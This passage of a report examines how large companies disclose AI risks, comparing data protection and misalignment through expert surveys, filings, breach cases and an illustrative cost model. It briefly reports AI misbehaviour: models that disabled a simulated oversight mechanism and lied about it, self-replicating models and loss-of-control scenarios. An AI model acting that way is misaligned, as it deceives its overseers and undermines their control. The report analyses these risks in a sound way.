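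Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, power centralisation 18.0%, competitive dynamics 16.6% and false information 12.8%. Eighteen of the 24 risks got at least 10%. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% and only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

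These numbers are very high, but an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a harm such as a total surveillance state. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that in a year. An expert who added up losses of $20 billion a year from AI-assisted cybercrime would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The 21.5% therefore covers all three kinds of harm, and is not the experts' estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people, let alone that it causes human extinction.

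The percentages also can't be added together, because the risks can overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would end in catastrophe.

The experts may also be more worried than most people who know about AI. The researchers invited 826 people through two of their four recruitment channels, and about 20% took part. People who already fear AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. Each expert also estimated the harm only from risks they claimed to know well, and specialists may well overrate the risks they specialize in. Saeri and colleagues make both points, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate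 predictions) do. They say their estimates are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so the platforms' numbers could still be several times lower.

This bias should affect the size of the numbers more than their order, because a specialist in privacy has the same reason to exaggerate as a specialist in misalignment. The order can also be partly checked, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. No risk was picked by even a third of the experts, so they did not share one main fear.

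### Privacy and misalignment side by side

In the supplement to the disclosure study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, under business as usual, at 44.0% for loss of privacy and 39.3% for misalignment. On this measure, the companies' apparent preference for privacy agrees with the experts' estimates, so the difference between the two groups is not simply that companies worry about small risks and experts about large ones.

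Much of this result depends on what counts as "severe", the level just below "catastrophic". For privacy, severe harm begins with a breach affecting more than a million people, which already happens without AI. For physical harm, the same level covers mass casualties of up to a million deaths. The scale therefore rates a large data breach the same as a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people. Hardly anyone would consider these equally bad, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions may not be equivalent across types of harm.

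Misalignment ranks above false information if only catastrophic harm is counted. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the experts' figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information. When severe harm is included, false information is well ahead, at 51.9% to 39.3%. On the combined figures, a risk that will probably do a good deal of damage can therefore rank above one that will probably do less but might do far more. The catastrophic figures are more useful to anyone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, while a company planning for the next five years might reasonably use the combined ones.

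The experts disagreed widely about misalignment. Some thought AI systems had already shown they could deceive people, and that developers had no adequate way to control this. Others said today's systems have no goals of their own, and that any harm would come from human values the systems had picked up. An average of about 17% can result from many people answering 2% and a few answering 60%.

### How closely disclosure follows severity

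Saeri and colleagues also tested whether companies acknowledge the risks that experts consider worst. They ranked 23 risks by how many of the largest 100 companies acknowledged them, ranked the same risks by the likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm, and calculated Spearman's rho, which measures how well two rankings agree. A rho of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they had nothing to do with each other. (They left out the welfare of AI systems, because the experts had interpreted that question in different ways.)

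The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The researchers describe the two as uncorrelated, but with only 23 risks, the interval is wide enough to allow quite different conclusions. Companies could be distinctly quieter about the risks that experts fear most (−0.54) or slightly more open about them (0.28). They probably don't acknowledge risks in anything close to the experts' order, since that would require a strongly positive correlation.

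The severity ranking is also rather fragile because all 23 likelihoods lie between 29% and 54%. Discrimination and misalignment, for example, are practically tied at 39.4% and 39.3%. If the experts' true opinions differed slightly from these averages, many risks would change places, and such errors tend to push a correlation towards zero. Ranking the risks by catastrophic harm alone would also change the order and might change the correlation.

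The experts judged harm to the whole world, but a company has more reason to write about what could happen to its own business and customers, so severity may not be the right yardstick for what it discloses. The Delphi study also asked experts to rate how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did correlate with disclosure. For each additional point of vulnerability, a company in the largest 100 was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk, with an interval from 4.0 to 10.8.

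Companies therefore seem to pay some attention to the risks that could hit them, though technology and media companies may explain part of this result. Experts rated that sector extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and its companies acknowledged nearly all of them more often than other companies did. The relationship is also weak in absolute terms, since companies failed to acknowledge a risk 77% of the time even when experts considered their sector extremely vulnerable to it.

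### The companies that build the models

The largest 100 companies included 13 that develop general-purpose AI models. These 13 acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 across all 100. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination, nine loss of privacy, four dangerous capabilities, and two (15%) misalignment.

Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities and only two acknowledged misalignment, and all of them develop general-purpose models. None of the 87 companies that only deploy AI mentioned either risk.

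The two companies that acknowledged misalignment were Alphabet, which owns Google, and IBM. Alphabet's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets out which model abilities would call for extra precautions. It covers misalignment only briefly, stating that protecting against systems that act adversarially towards humans may require additions to the framework. The study credits both companies equally, although IBM is more specific, warning that AI agents might misapply a learned goal in a new situation or use deception to achieve a goal.

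Developers say more about dangerous capabilities, and some large ones do write about catastrophic risk in documents meant to discuss it. Alphabet's framework describes a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself. Amazon's safety framework warns that a model able to automate AI research could speed up the development of systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction.

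The 15% figure for misalignment is easy to overinterpret because it covers only 13 companies, and one more acknowledgement would have raised it to 23%. The group is also mixed. Model development was the main AI role of only three companies (Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba). The others included Apple, Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile, which all build models of some kind but earn most of their money in other ways.

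More importantly, the researchers sampled only listed companies, which excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so including their companies would probably have raised the figures. The researchers also left out model cards, the documents developers publish about individual models, because they wanted to study companies, not products. Developers often report tests for dangerous abilities in model cards. The study is therefore good evidence about large companies in general but poor evidence about frontier developers.

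The Delphi experts expected the most from developers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated general-purpose developers' responsibility at 4.9 for both misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They rated deployers' responsibility at 3.8 for misalignment, 4.1 for dangerous capabilities and 4.3 for loss of privacy. They held deployers somewhat more responsible for privacy than for misalignment, but still responsible for both.

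### What companies tell their investors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is based on a search of more than 30,000 annual 10-K reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business. Some of them may worry more about other people's AI than their own, and some may have copied a paragraph from competitors.

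The researchers, from Maastricht University, then read the AI passages of 50 companies closely. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk. On average, a filing contained about 11 sentences on legal risks such as new regulation and lawsuits, eight on competition, and two on reputation. Another five covered harms that also matter to society, most often cyberattacks, fraud, and the company's own privacy and security problems. None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous capabilities, or about job losses or environmental damage from AI.

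Alphabet, one of the 50, published a framework about AI systems that might copy themselves, but its 10-K that year contained nothing that the Maastricht researchers classed as a dangerous capability. Alphabet knew about the risk, so ignorance can't explain the omission. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies only have to disclose what is material to the business or its investors, and that fear of liability may discourage them from disclosing more. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) likewise calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive".

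This is a good reason not to treat 10-Ks as a list of everything a company worries about, but it doesn't fully explain what they leave out. A model that acquired resources and copied itself without permission would also be terrible for Alphabet's shareholders, probably long before it killed anyone, so the company could truthfully describe it as a business risk. Lawyers may leave it out because it seems too remote, because other companies don't mention it, or because a plaintiff could quote it later.

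Some filings mention events that would concern a safety researcher, but they describe the consequences for the company. Meta's 10-K for 2025 warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. It also warns about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it lists as valuable intellectual property. A safety researcher would worry mainly that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for an attack. Keeping the weights secure would help prevent both the loss to the company and the attack.

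Microsoft is vaguer in its 10-K, warning that algorithms or training methods may be flawed, which could cover anything from a bad product recommendation to a seriously misaligned model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found such general language in every group of companies they studied. They also found that the largest technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse or faulty data and rarely discussed their own part in it.

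An IPO prospectus from OpenAI or Anthropic would be a more telling test than any of these filings, because the company's lawyers would have to decide whether to list under "risk factors" the extinction risk that its chief executive has warned about.

### Privacy in the S&P 500

Most large American companies now disclose AI as a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* that 72% of S&P 500 companies did so in filings available by 15 August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58% for 2024. The Conference Board's later report, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, raised the 2025 figure to 83%, using data as of December.

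The counts are somewhat generous. They include robotics and other kinds of automation, as CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) notes, and risks to the company alone, such as a failed AI project. The 24 risks in the MIT repository don't include the risk that competitors might use AI better. This probably explains much of the difference between the 83% figure for the S&P 500 and the estimated 38% of the world's largest 1,000 companies that acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks.

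Privacy is not near the top here either. Reputational damage led the August count with 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity with 20%. Only 13 companies listed privacy as a risk in its own right. Another 24 mentioned it as a threat to their reputation, and 17 mentioned data breaches under cybersecurity. Together these are at most 54 companies, or about 11% of the index. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, 54% of respondents called personal privacy relevant.

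A company may classify the risk of a customer data leak, or privacy risk in general, under reputation, security or law, because a leak hurts the company mainly through bad publicity, fines and lost customers. The connection between privacy and AI seems more explicit in Europe. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes privacy risk among large European companies as "increasingly inseparable from AI governance" and reports that some companies treat limits on data use as a condition for using more AI.

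Companies can disclose more about AI risk without being more concerned about it. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, reviewed 503 filings from S&P 500 companies and found that 380 had expanded their language on AI risk in 2025. Once most companies in an industry disclose AI risk, leaving it out becomes a legal risk. The jump in disclosure from 12% to 83% in two years probably reflects some real concern and a lot of copying.

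### How much silence proves

A company can work on a risk without writing about it, and hallucination is the clearest example. In McKinsey's survey, 71% of organisations were working to reduce it, yet only 16% of the world's largest 100 companies publicly acknowledged that AI might produce false information. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and some companies may have described the problem as poor reliability, which the MIT study counts separately. Still, it's unlikely that most of the largest 100 companies are unaware that chatbots make things up.

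The MIT study contains a smaller piece of evidence for the same point. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without naming any of the 24 risks. Companies rarely explained which risk a measure addressed. If a company says that a human reviews its AI systems' output, the review might be meant to catch invented facts, biased decisions or an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

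The researchers emailed the companies to try to find missing documents. Of the 173 that received the email, 16 replied, which is too few to show that the collection was complete. The replies also don't show what work companies keep to themselves.

Companies can also acknowledge a risk without doing much about it. Research on environmental reporting, which Saeri and colleagues cite, finds that companies sometimes disclose strategically instead of changing what they do. Writing a paragraph about fairness takes little effort, so the 41% for discrimination may overstate companies' work on it, whereas the 16% for false information almost certainly understates their work on hallucination.

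Even so, hidden work is a less convincing explanation for companies' silence on misalignment than for their silence on hallucination. Surveys confirm that companies work on hallucination, but there is much less evidence of private work on the largest risks. Only 29% of organisations in McKinsey's survey were working to reduce autonomous or unintended actions by AI, and most such actions would fall far short of what a safety researcher would call catastrophic. Some of the 98 companies that didn't acknowledge misalignment are presumably trying to control badly behaved AI agents, but very few are likely to have an undisclosed programme to prevent an AI takeover.

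Banks and insurers show most clearly that what companies disclose depends on more than their vulnerability. The Delphi experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, loss of privacy, dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Of the 21 financial companies in the largest 100, 11 acknowledged fraud and six acknowledged loss of privacy, but none acknowledged dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Banks already lose money to fraud and data leaks and have records of those losses, but for catastrophic misalignment they have only the estimates of experts who disagree with one another.

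## The case for putting data protection first

A bank's risk officer would find it normal for an annual report to mention fraud and data leaks but not misalignment. The bank can do something about fraud and leaks, and its directors may end up in court if it does nothing. The risk officer could accept this reasoning and still believe that AI might one day kill a great many people, because the argument is only about how one company that uses AI should spend its limited money and attention.

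### Losses that companies have already suffered

In spring 2023, a Samsung employee pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, and another had it write the minutes of an entire meeting. Korean media reported the incidents in early April, according to Fortune (2023), and about a month later Samsung banned generative AI, with dismissal as a possible penalty. Bangkok Post's *Samsung bans staff use of AI over data leak* reports that the company worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents agreed that such tools were a security risk.

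Samsung later called the ban temporary. It doesn't seem to have published an estimate of what the leak cost, and no evidence has emerged that a competitor saw the code. The clearest harm came from the ban, because Samsung's engineers lost a tool that engineers elsewhere could still use.

Privacy regulators can fine AI companies, but the best-known fine was overturned. In late 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had told users too little about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that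 the court held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European base nine months before the fine. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator will presumably take up the allegations.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. European fines over that launch therefore currently total zero. Regulators got more done without fines. After the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. A ban or a year's delay could easily cost a large company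 more than €15 million.

OpenAI and Meta both build models, so their troubles are only indirect evidence about deployers. But the GDPR also covers a shop or a bank that handles customers' data. Privacy penalties can be very large even when AI isn't involved. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for making false statements about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

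Hallucinations have cost companies much less in the cases where the amount is known. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Deloitte Australia lost more in 2025, when it refunded the last instalment of a fee of about A$440,000 after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in its report for a government department. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model.

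These sums are trivial for an airline or a large consultancy, and the embarrassment probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund. Company lawyers have focused more on the reasoning in the Air Canada case. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it treats a chatbot's statements as the company's own, like anything else on its website.

A more serious incident in 2026 began with an outside AI tool used by an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker compromised the tool, Context.ai, and used it to take over the employee's Google account. The attacker then got into Vercel's own systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings an app reads when it runs, which can include passwords and access keys. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, but many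 people evidently don't mark them.

Vercel brought in Google's security firm Mandiant, notified the police and told the affected customers to replace their credentials. It also gave customers stronger default protection for these settings. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after the first announcement. Vercel gives no figure for the cost, but repairs lasting that long must have been expensive. The incident happened without any AI model having to misbehave, after an ordinary company connected a small AI supplier to an employee's work account, as thousands of other companies have presumably done.

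### What a breach costs

The most widely quoted figures on breach costs come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It puts the average cost at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before, and attributes the rise to detection, escalation and lost business. The average in the United States was $11.5 million, according to the law blog Alston Privacy.

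The figures for AI are less clear. In its press release, IBM (2026) reports that a quarter of malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware, and that these cost $6 million on average. But IBM's web page for the same report gives that average for "model inversion", a much narrower kind of attack that extracts training data from a model. Both averages could be $6 million, but one of the descriptions may be a mistake.

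IBM also sells security products, and one of the study's findings is that extensive use of AI in security saves $1.93 million per breach. IBM therefore has no reason to want the averages lower, though this doesn't make them wrong. A more important limitation is that every organisation in the study had a breach. If an average breach costs $4.99 million, a company with a 5% annual chance of one should expect to lose about $250,000 a year.

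### Learning from frequent losses

A company with a 5% yearly chance of a breach can expect one about every 20 years, so it won't learn much from its own history. But among 1,000 such companies, about 50 will have a breach every year, and security firms, insurers and regulators can compare what went wrong. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or software interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%), both of which a security team can check for immediately.

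Reported data breaches in the United States rose in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of that increase may come from more reporting, but companies still have more cases to learn from.

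Attackers' methods also change so quickly that last year's experience isn't enough. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. The same month, Spain's data protection agency was investigating the first breach by an AI agent reported to it. According to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), the agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data in a single sequence. A risk officer who reads about these attacks can ask whether the company's own systems would have stopped them.

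A company can measure whether its data protection precautions work. If it blocks staff from pasting customer records into chatbots, it can count the attempts before and after. It can hire people to attack its systems, fix the weaknesses they find, and hire them again a year later.

Companies get no such feedback on their efforts to prevent global catastrophes. A retailer could spend $10 million a year on preventing one, see no catastrophe for 20 years, and still not know whether the money had helped. That makes the money easy to waste, even if the risk is large, and a risk officer has to justify the budget every year.

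### What directors have to oversee

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important problems to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court made the test more precise in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

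This test is hard for plaintiffs to meet because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But they sometimes succeed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, the company's most important compliance risk.

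A lawyer could reasonably tell the board of a hospital or bank that customer data matters to it as food safety does to a food company. So far the courts have been more lenient about data. In 2021 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Marriott's directors over a huge breach of guests' data, and in 2022 it dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The SolarWinds plaintiffs had not shown that the directors let the company break any law, and the court was reluctant to hold directors liable for managing an ordinary business risk badly.

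Directors have more legal cause to worry about privacy than about catastrophe. Privacy laws govern how a company handles personal data, so a board that ignores repeated warnings about leaks may be knowingly letting the company break the law. Few laws, if any, require a retailer to address the extinction risk from an AI model it rents. Directors also owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so losses to everyone else count mainly through what they cost the company.

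The duty requires a board to have and use a reporting system, but it doesn't require the system to work well. A board could meet it with a quarterly slide on data incidents that nobody reads closely. Many boards do not do even that much for AI. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, only 35% of boards had formally made AI part of their oversight. Fear of lawsuits is therefore probably a better explanation of why boards that discuss AI start with data and compliance than of how much they do overall.

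### Customers who ask before they buy

Many deployers also sell to other businesses, which often ask about data before they sign, as in the questionnaire FS-ISAC wrote for banks. A supplier that can't say where a bank's prompts go or how long it keeps them may lose the sale. Some customers want zero data retention, a contract term under which an AI provider does not store their prompts and outputs. Others ask for proof that an outside auditor has checked the supplier's security.

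Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that investment in AI governance is becoming "a pragmatic requirement for market entry". Survey figures in Stanford HAI's report partly support this. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, already influences responsible AI decisions at 36% of organisations, although no law generally requires it. In the same survey, 30% of respondents said that responsible AI policies had increased customer trust, and 28% said that they had improved business outcomes such as revenue. However, respondents were judging their own companies' policies, and 16% said that these had slowed products down.

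A breach at the startup Mercor suggests how much business a company can lose after a data failure. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects apps to AI services. Developers typically download the library millions of times a day. Security staff found and removed the code within hours, but Mercor was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group of hackers then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

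After the breach, Mercor brought in outside investigators and promised to keep customers and contractors informed. Meta still paused its work with the company, according to The Next Web (2026). The same article describes a lawsuit alleging that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions (OECD, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, 2026). Meta probably paused the work to protect its own trade secrets rather than personal privacy, since Mercor's files might have revealed how Meta trains its models.

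Mercor survived its data breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. The talks were at an early stage and might have failed. Even so, investors were apparently willing to consider a company that had lost one of its most important customers because of a breach, perhaps because demand for its services was growing so fast. A company with slower growth or less patient customers might not have recovered so easily.

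A breach also creates a lot of work for the finance and legal departments. According to PYMNTS's *The New Cyber Math for CFOs* (2026), one attack can now create hundreds of overlapping duties to customers, suppliers, insurers and regulators. PYMNTS suggests that finance chiefs track "obligation density", which is sensible because a company with 400 customer contracts that each require notice of a breach has reasons to prevent one beyond protecting its files.

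Procurement also tends to spread priorities from company to company. When a bank asks its software supplier about data retention, the supplier has to ask the AI provider behind its product. Hardly anyone in this chain asks about extinction risk, so a supplier gains little business by preparing an answer. Customers' questions make data protection profitable for suppliers, but that doesn't show they are the right questions.

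### Departments that already exist

When companies started using generative AI, they mostly gave responsibility for it to existing staff. Information security is the main owner of AI governance at 21% of organisations, according to Stanford HAI, which counts fraud and privacy as part of that function. Risk and compliance departments are the main owner at 19%, dedicated AI governance roles at 17%, and data and analytics departments at 13%. Only 5% of organisations have no main owner, down from 9% a year earlier.

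Dedicated roles are becoming more common, though less quickly than some summaries suggest. Stanford HAI says in its highlights that these roles "grew 17%", and Zweifel-Keegan repeats the figure, but in the underlying chart the share of organisations that gave such roles the main responsibility rose from 14% to 17%. The share that gave it to risk and compliance rose more, from 13% to 19%.

Using existing departments makes economic sense. An information security team already has monitoring software, contacts at suppliers and a plan for responding to incidents at any hour. Adding a chatbot to the systems it monitors costs much less than building a new team. A compliance department that handles customers' data deletion requests can add the chatbot's logs to its search. Nobody at the company has comparable experience with catastrophic risk, and the company would have trouble judging whether someone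 it hired to work on it was competent.

But departments tend to find the problems they know how to look for. If information security owns AI governance, the company will probably find many security problems but may miss an agent that stays within its permissions and still ruins a project. The ownership figures are therefore better evidence of why companies order their priorities this way than of whether the order is right.

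Companies also need better security before they can make much use of AI agents. When Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked about the main obstacles to using agents at full scale, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty. A manager who wants agents to handle invoices has to satisfy the security team first, so people who mainly want the agents end up funding data protection.

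### What a deployer can change

Most importantly, a deployer can usually fix its own leaks. Samsung could stop staff from uploading code, and Vercel could give its customers safer default settings. The most common causes of AI breaches in IBM's study were in the systems around the model, which a deployer or its suppliers can fix without changing the model.

A deployer can't retrain the model, though. It can switch to another developer, but losing one customer among millions will rarely change a developer's plans, and the new developer's model may carry much the same risk.

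Suppose a company that deploys AI is worth $20 billion and faces a 5% chance each year of a data breach costing $50 million, about ten times the average in IBM's study. It also faces a 0.1% chance each year of a global catastrophe from AI, in which it could lose at most its entire value. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Data breach | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 5% | 0.1% |
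| Most the company can lose | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $2.5 million | $20 million |
| Share of the chance the company can remove | One half | One millionth |
| Yearly value to the company of removing it | $1.25 million | $20 |

If a control that costs $1 million a year halves the chance of a breach, it saves an expected $1.25 million, or $250,000 more than it costs. The catastrophe's expected cost is eight times the breach's, or $20 million. But if the company can reduce the chance of catastrophe by only one part in a million, it should pay at most $20 to do so.

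So even a company that counts catastrophe as the larger expected loss can sensibly spend its money on data protection. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the probability of catastrophe. If the yearly chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the effort would still be worth only $200. To justify a $1 million programme at the original 0.1%, the company would have to cut that chance by 5%, and it's hard to see how a retailer or a regional bank could do that.

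The case for the breach control is the more fragile half of the example. If the yearly chance of a breach were 4%, the control would only break even. If instead a breach cost IBM's average of $4.99 million rather than $50 million, the control would save about $125,000 a year, for a net loss of $875,000. Not every control is worth funding, so a company should check the numbers for each one. But it can do so with evidence from other companies' breaches, whereas the one-in-a-million figure for catastrophe is a guess.

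The same arithmetic can give a very different answer for a frontier developer. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces the same 0.1% chance but can remove 1% of that risk by testing its models more carefully. The testing would be worth $5 million a year to its shareholders. For both deployers and developers, the calculation also leaves out what everyone outside the company would lose.

### Are familiar risks just easier to remember?

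Psychologists have a less flattering explanation for companies' priorities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Executives can easily think of companies that had data breaches, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction for them to recall.

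Experience can mislead people about rare disasters in another way. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had students learn about gambles by pressing buttons and watching the results. The students usually sampled so few results that they seldom or never saw the rare outcome, and they gave it less weight than its probability warranted. Students who read the probabilities in advance tended to give it too much weight. Companies mostly learn from experience. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a company has a 98% chance of going 20 years without seeing it, and its managers may come to think it impossible.

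Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that more Americans bought flood insurance just after a flood in their area, and that the effect faded over about nine years. A flood is usually weak evidence about the chance of another ten years later, so many of these people were probably reacting to a fresh memory. A board that asks about data security the week after a competitor's breach may be doing the same.

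IBM's study offers some evidence that companies can also act on a threat they haven't experienced. In a follow-up in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning about the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models. In the original study, 64% had planned to spend more after a breach. But every organisation in the follow-up had recently had a breach of its own, so its managers had a vivid example to remember. Companies can also easily drop plans to spend money, and a threat to a company's own data is much more familiar than a threat to humanity.

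Availability bias probably leads executives to underestimate the chance of catastrophe. But in the illustrative calculation, correcting even an estimate that was 100 times too low would raise the value of the company's effort only from $20 to $2,000. The bias would matter more if it also led executives to underestimate how much they could reduce the risk. A very large customer, or a group of customers that all demanded the same safety tests, might have much more influence than one part in a million.

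The bias may do more damage when the risk is a rare disaster that the company can prevent. Suppose the same $20 billion deployer lets AI agents edit its core financial records, with a 0.5% yearly chance that they corrupt the records and cause a $2 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A $1 million control that removes a fifth of that chance saves an expected $2 million, more than the breach control does. In McKinsey's survey, far fewer organisations were working on autonomous or unintended actions by AI than on cybersecurity. A company that has never seen an agent ruin its records could easily rank that risk below a data leak and lose money as a result.

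## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

In the invented example, a deployer should pay at most $20 a year to help prevent a global catastrophe, because the calculation includes only the company's own losses. Safety researchers start with the losses to everyone, and argue that an AI catastrophe might be permanent as well as vast, so the world couldn't count on learning from it and would need protection in place beforehand. Economists can explain why a company that looks after its own interests well would still do too little to prevent one.

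### Harm that nobody can undo

More than 100 experts helped to produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It covers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Some experts think even human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

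Such a disaster would need a system with abilities such as deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans, a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems weren't capable enough, although there were early signs in laboratories. When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

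That conclusion is now a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel also found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions.

"Irreversible" needs a careful definition, because people recover from terrible events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count a severe disruption as permanent loss if humanity can still preserve or recover its existence, enough of its civilisation and meaningful control over its future. It also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers. In simplified form:

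Chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance of no recovery) + (chance of no catastrophe × chance of permanent loss anyway)

The last part could cover a gradual route, such as people handing over decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

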